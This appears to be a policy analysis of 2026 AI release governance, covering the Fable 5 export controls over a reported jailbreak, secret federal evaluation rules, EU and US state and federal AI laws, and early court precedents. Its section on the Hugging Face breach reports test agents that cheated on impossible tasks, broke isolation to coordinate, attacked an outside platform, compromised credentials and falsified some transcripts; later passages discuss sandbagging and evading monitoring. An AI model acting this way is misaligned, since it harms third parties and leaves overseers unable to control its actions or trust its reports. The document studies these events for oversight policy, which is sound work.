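David Sacks, the White House adviser who had stressed that the June executive order forbade new licensing, defended the export controls the next day. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's full hacking abilities, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

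Sacks's best argument was that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 was the same model behind guardrails, so its safety depended on them, and a way around them would be alarming even if the first output it produced was trivial. Anthropic answered that its classifiers deliberately blocked a wide range of harmless requests, so a jailbreak could unlock some of these without unlocking anything dangerous. The company believed that every jailbreak reported so far had done only this. Amazon's result fits Anthropic's explanation better, but it doesn't rule out a worse jailbreak that nobody had yet found.

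The two sides also disagree about the refusal. Anthropic's source said the government never explained the threat, which would have made it hard to fix. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, which weakens this excuse, but 90 minutes was not enough time to train and test a new classifier. The company had one ready within 18 days, with the models offline and the government helping.

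The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* recounts that officials also faulted Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 before a new federal clearinghouse existed. This complaint is weak because the June executive order gave officials until early July to set up the clearinghouse, and its job was to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, not to approve models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

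The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If officials were acting on such intelligence, the argument about Amazon's report addressed only part of their reasons, and outsiders still cannot judge whether the order was justified.

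### A guarantee that no test could supply

Anthropic could not easily tell what would end the order, because officials described at least three different conditions. Sacks wanted the company to patch the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Wired reported that officials wanted a guarantee against all jailbreaks.

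No test can provide such a guarantee, because it would have to cover every possible request. If a model can read 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible requests of only ten tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip (about 80 years for a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and still warned that no evaluation could cover every attack.

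A long run of clean results is less reassuring about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker searches for the rare request that works and can then reuse it. A single success disproves the guarantee, which no number of failed attempts can prove.

The word "jailbreak" is also vague in computer security, because a defender and an attacker can send a model the same request to find flaws in code. Anthropic predicted that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but the prediction was probably right, because the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

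In the end, officials accepted much less than a guarantee. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. DW reports that Lutnick tied lifting the controls to such commitments. When he partly cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote of "significant progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), which was too vague for another company to work out what it would have to do.

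Anthropic admitted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

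Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same work, and probably low on the second. It might score high on the third, because the request was simple. The result would depend on the weight given to each answer, which the draft did not specify. The scale would still have helped in June, because Sacks and Amodei would have been arguing about the same four questions. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so a regulator would need to set the weights.

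### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 partners got access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

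OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making such a process "the long-term default". It reported that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own, and so had not reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. But it also wrote that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. It did not name any test result that would end the restriction. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

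The executive order of 2 June was meant to make these decisions more regular. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

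Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and declined to publish it. The Next Web reports that the threshold for coverage is classified and the framework itself is not, but an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

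The framework is known only through leaks. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. This leaves out open models, although nobody can recall them once they are published. The framework also splits the review among various officials instead of giving it to one agency.

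The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government had handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

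Some of this secrecy is sensible, since leaked test questions would make contamination and sandbagging easier. That justifies hiding the questions, but not the definitions, the procedure or the means of appeal. The government has also paused a source of public evidence. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, officials told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviews while they put the order into effect.

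### One complaint, two remedies

Supporters and opponents of licensing disliked the Fable 5 order equally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that the government's feud with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Sacks denied that the feud and the order were connected. Anthropic took a similar position to Transformer's. Two days before the order, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and the company still supported this after the order, but under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

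Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, blamed Anthropic for inviting strict controls. But he called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals would ignore export rules and that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

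A published standard would meet most of Transformer's objection. It would not satisfy Thierer, who also objected to the centralised control of advanced computing, or Jenkins, who thinks policing models is the wrong job. The two camps therefore agree that a standard is missing, but they would disagree over a proposal to create one. Several members of Congress have since drafted bills that would do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but its legality is a separate question from whether the evidence justified it.

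### The Hugging Face breach

On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6's wider release, OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased internal model. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

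Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Before that investigation finished, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers. It also reported that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

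The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. A badly made test and a false belief about its scoring thus helped cause real harm, much as a model's guesses about what testers want can change its score.

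OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What six days could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August. The extra time allowed them to get a fuller set of records from OpenAI after they complained of gaps. They also learned, only on the last visit, that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

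They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. From these they could establish the order of events, how the agents divided the work, and that agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their task. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

Three people could not read all the records, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but a different count would hardly change the main finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack.

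The limits on scope matter more to a regulator. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own systems. The investigation also left out OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, and the researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not say whether OpenAI should have caught it sooner or whether it could happen again.

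OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The researchers say that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have the same worry, because its access would not depend on companies' invitations.

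### Why a test before release came too late

The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring tests before public launch would therefore not have applied to it, however strict the pass mark.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. For the previous two weeks, the government had been overseeing its release and deciding which customers could use it. A test of the model's hacking skill could have shown officials that it might do damage if it escaped, but not that OpenAI's agents could reach one another and the outside world. To learn that, someone would have had to inspect the company's network and monitoring while the agents were running.

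The August framework would probably not have caught the problem either, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible rather than early versions. The framework does restrict employees' access to a model during the review and require detailed logs. These rules might limit internal accidents, but they cover only the last 30 days and only models that a company plans to sell.

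Preventing a similar breach would require rules for models in internal use. They could require developers to confirm that agents are isolated before a dangerous test and to keep logs that the agents cannot alter. Embedded evaluators could watch for problems during development. These measures might not have prevented the July breach, but they would have applied to the model involved when it happened.

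### What each camp can fairly claim

Advocates of precaution can cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that voluntary controls fail. A leading company lost track of its own agents during a test it knew was about hacking, and the victim noticed the breach first. Their case for the Fable 5 order is weaker, because nobody has shown that it prevented an attack, and the other models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated stayed on sale. The order also kept Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to repair software. Anyone who wants officials to act on doubt should explain what would have stopped them from issuing an order like this one.

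The Fable 5 order gives opponents of test-based rules good evidence that officials can use one ambiguous finding to shut down a product. They cannot blame a testing law, though, because there wasn't one. The Hugging Face breach supports their claim that a model's score matters less than the conditions in which it runs. But the breach also makes harm from AI agents harder to call speculative, and it supports regulating those conditions rather than having no rules.

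The breach exposes a gap in the case for gathering evidence first. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a duty to report would not have helped Hugging Face during the attack. That duty would have to come with a duty to monitor, and it should also cover near misses. OpenAI disclosed in August that earlier incidents had occurred during training. If it had recognised and reported them at the time, outsiders might have asked about its controls before July.

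Supporters of disclosure usually want to require it of developers, but the Fable 5 order is a reason to require it of regulators too. On 12 June Anthropic told officials by phone that other models could do everything described in Amazon's report. The officials rejected the argument, and Lutnick's letter did not address it. If the law had required written reasons, he would have had to explain why the report justified withdrawing Fable 5 when weaker models could do the same things.

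## How AI laws and bills treat doubtful test results

When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, there was no published standard for what evidence Anthropic would need to bring it back. The European Union and several American states have written rules that are more specific about evidence, and members of Congress have drafted others. This section compares how they handle doubt by asking what brings a model under each rule, what evidence the developer must provide, who must prove what, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

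### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The European Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

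Developers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways.

Signatories to the code must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation to reduce two of the weaknesses that let dangerous models pass: under-elicitation and deception by the model during a test, such as sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the methods the code suggests, including more computing time, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. It also notes that testers must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. A developer that allowed 64,000 tokens per question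 when likely attackers could use five million would struggle to claim it had complied.

A signatory also has to define levels of risk in advance and decide which ones it will accept. When it compares a model with those levels, it must add an "appropriate" safety margin, though the code doesn't specify a number. The margin has to allow for "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments", for later improvements in the model, and for safeguards that fail. If a company set its limit at 60%, a score of 56% would count as within the limit only if the company could justify a margin of less than four points.

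Signatories may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. On paper, then, an inconclusive result counts against the developer. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". But the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, using risk levels and a margin that it chooses. An optimistic company could satisfy the wording with a margin that the health-security official would consider far too small.

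Outside evaluators are one check on that optimism, and the code generally requires them. A company that cannot find qualified ones must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code also addresses false alarms by allowing lighter duties for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. But the AI Act shifts the burden of proof to the Commission when it wants to require new safeguards. Its own evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A score of 56% on a disputed virology test might well be a serious concern, but a developer's lawyers would argue that it was not substantiated. The Commission can therefore lack the evidence to step in even when doubt should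 have led the developer to hold the model back.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

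The law sets no standard for the quality of the assessments. Suppose a developer's framework calls for strong safeguards at a score of 60% and mentions no margin. If its model scores 56%, and the developer publishes the score and releases the model with ordinary safeguards, it has complied. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but would have to show that the developer had broken its own framework or another requirement, such as the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly relies on a poor test therefore faces little legal risk, unless it conceals a flaw it knows about.

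SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and evaluations complicate this part of the law. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations is sensible, because otherwise researchers who provoke deception to study it would have to report each case. But it would have made it hard to decide whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died, and the agents were in an evaluation when they evaded OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had designed that evaluation to test hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably would not apply. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents were deceiving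 a scorer and not the company.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

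### Audits

Illinois went further with an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, which requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts only in January 2028. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must be suitably experienced and must get all the material it needs.

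The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could find that the developer ran the test it promised, got 56%, and correctly applied its rule about 60%. The audit would not assess whether 60% was a sensible threshold or whether a week of testing was enough. It would still catch a company that quietly skipped a promised test, and it requires much better access than outside testers usually get.

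California then passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition fits a review of procedures better than a new test of what a model can do, although *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents SB 813 as a framework for assessing potential safety risks.

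The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Lofgren had made the same complaint about the tests in SB 1047. The objection is weaker for auditors, because rules on their independence don't depend on the science of evaluation being mature, though rules on their technical competence do, at least partly.

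| Instrument | What brings a model under it | Evidence owed | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Well-elicited tests, usually with outside evaluators | Developer must determine that risks are acceptable | Developer must allow for doubt in a safety margin |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and summaries of results | State must show a breach of the law or of the developer's framework | Developer decides under its own framework |
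| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois act | Large developers of frontier models | Framework, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Developer must satisfy an auditor that it kept its own rules | Developer decides; the auditor checks that it followed its rules |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | They govern verifiers and auditors, not models | Proof that the verifier or auditor qualifies | The verifier or auditor must meet the state's criteria | They set no rule for the model |

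Audits are spreading before there is agreement on what they should cover. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar scheme is feasible. In early December 2026, the White House's task force on advanced AI gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A company could meet that deadline even if it gave its auditor very little to examine.

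### Who could block a model under the federal bills

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. They differ most on what would have to happen before an official could stop a release.

The oldest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced in September 2025 by the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a model above 10²⁶ operations without taking part. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release its model whatever its score. The department would use the results to advise Congress on stricter rules. The bill largely follows the argument for gathering evidence first, but adds a much heavier penalty. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks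 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Their version provided for model reports, independent audits, incident reporting, and uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, later put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

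*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what showing |
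|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The statute bars deployment | The developer did not take part in testing |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The federal government | The model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to measure it against |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | None at first: the model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government standards |

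The MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers, who could not release a model without approval. An official who found the evidence inconclusive could therefore block a release by doing nothing. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of the Trump administration's existing approach. A statute would at least give developers something to appeal to, which Anthropic lacked in June, but the predictability of decisions would still depend on the standard for granting a licence.

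The SAFE draft has the same double wording as Amodei's proposal for a federal power to block releases, so it is unclear who bears the burden of proof. A model that scored 56% might fall short of the safety standards without seeming unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act avoids this conflict by having no binding standards, but that gives officials more room to decide what "dangerous" means.

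The SAFE draft does the most to address the weaknesses of tests run just before release. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before sale, so the rule could have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, whatever the tests found.

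The bill's timetable is a problem because the Secretary would gain its strongest power, emergency orders to halt a model, almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary would have few of the evaluations meant to inform those orders. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the leading time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

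### What a computing threshold misses

Nearly all these rules use test scores only once a model is already covered for another reason, usually the amount of computing used to train it. That amount has advantages as a trigger because a model cannot change it by underperforming on purpose, nobody has to draw out the model's full abilities to measure it, and the developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts.

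Training compute is a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms instead of more computing, so a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own may miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, in Chinese). He also said that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, though he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

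On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures include the training that follows a model's initial training, as SB 53 requires, so the numbers are not low because later training was left out. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers "most" models and is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. If they did, the state laws still cover the models that have alarmed officials most, and the gap in coverage is among slightly less capable models.

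In California, a company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for the models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on smaller models anyway. A rival that trained just as efficiently could legally publish nothing about a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. The proposal would bring California into line with the presumption in the EU's AI Act, but the new threshold would soon be outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only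 10²⁵ in about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1). The lower threshold would then cover the same abilities that a threshold of 10²⁶ covers now.

Legislators can also provide for later changes to which models a law covers. SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature has to adopt them. The European Commission can act faster because it can designate an individual model, whatever its size. But an official who designates a model for its abilities has to rely on doubtful tests of those abilities, which is the problem a computing threshold was meant to avoid.

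According to backslashN, the worst consequence is for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If training a leading model takes less computing than negotiators assumed, more of the world's unmonitored computers could do it.

### Perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

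At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of eight, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

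Researchers measure this on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, teaches it to solve problems and behave like an assistant. Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. The company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

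Measuring perplexity avoids several problems with ordinary tests. The raw model faces no staged scenario, so evaluation awareness matters much less. A long text contains millions of tokens to predict, so there is almost no sampling error. Perplexity also reflects algorithmic progress, which a count of operations misses. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for setting limits. Comparing different companies' models would still require using the same text for all of them, and none of the companies could have trained on it.

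Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But he had three objections to basing a limit on loss, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports in detail.

First, loss does not measure the ability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

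Kaplan also thinks the loss, the only number the proposal relies on, is easy to game. A developer could sandbag at almost no cost by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong.

The remaining objection is that limiting only the first stage of training could push companies to make the same progress by putting more effort into the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks that models train on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

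Research on openly published models gives a rough estimate of how much the first objection matters. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose raw versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for leading closed models, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, especially once a cap left companies with only other ways to improve their models. They would presumably put more effort into those, so the cap would slow progress less.

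Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three require evaluations, so any measure accurate enough to be useful would share the weaknesses of testing. Still, loss is easy to measure and can supplement doubtful test results. If loss fell sharply but a model's test scores did not rise, that would be a good reason to ask whether the testers had elicited enough of the model's abilities.

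The proposed limits are voluntary, but the SAFE draft would allow similar mandatory ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI would have to choose what to measure, and every objection to perplexity would apply to that choice.

### What the texts leave open

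Only the EU code tells developers to correct a test score for what the testers may have missed, and it is the only enacted instrument that names sandbagging. The state laws leave elicitation to each company's framework. California's law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not specifically how many days they had or how many tokens the model could use.

Contamination and construct validity get less attention. The EU code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations whose results hold outside the test. That covers both problems in general terms, but the code does not specify how much weight to give a leaked question or when a written quiz can replace laboratory work. State law would let a company use the quiz if the company's own framework allowed it.

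The code's rule against deception during tests also requires more than current science can ensure. A company could follow it in good faith, using the best available methods, and still release a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

No enacted law sets a passing score. That was probably wise, given how quickly models outgrow tests, but someone still has to decide how much doubt about a result to accept. In Europe and the three states, the developer decides first. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would give much of that decision to federal officials. Under either arrangement, whoever decides must use their own judgment to apply words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" or "material" to a score that both sides can interpret their own way. If a developer sued over a blocked release, a judge would have to decide whether the official had interpreted the score reasonably.

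## What courts accept when the science is uncertain

Courts have issued few rulings about AI tests, but they have spent half a century ruling on regulators who acted on incomplete science, in disputes over leaded petrol, factory chemicals, nuclear waste and antibiotics in animal feed. Courts in the United States and Europe have often let governments act before anyone had proved harm, but they have been much less willing to let a regulator act merely because nobody had proved safety.

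### Leaded petrol and the meaning of danger

In the early 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Scientists knew that lead was toxic, that people could absorb it from the air, and that cars emitted about 90% of the lead in the air. But they could not isolate the harm done by exhaust fumes, because people also took in lead from food, and some children took it in from old paint. In 1973 the EPA concluded that the fumes posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years.

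The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. They treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify action as well as a large chance of a smaller one. By that reasoning, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people could count as much as a 1-in-10 chance of one that kills 1,000, because the expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases.

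The result depended on the wording of the law. Another section of the same act covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the judges read as requiring actual harm. The EPA also helped its case by publishing its reviews of the evidence, inviting comments and choosing a gradual cut over a ban. The judges cited an earlier case in which a court had acted on weaker evidence, an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that mining waste in Lake Superior could cause cancer. That court had given the company a reasonable time to stop discharging the waste.

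Advocates of precaution can cite *Ethyl* for the principle that a regulator need not wait until people have been harmed. *Ethyl* gives less support to the health-security official's claim that nobody can rule out a danger. The EPA knew how lead reached people and what it did to them, and was unsure mainly about how much exhaust fumes added to their exposure. An AI regulator who has only a quiz score knows much less about how the model would lead to harm.

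### Benzene and the burden of proof

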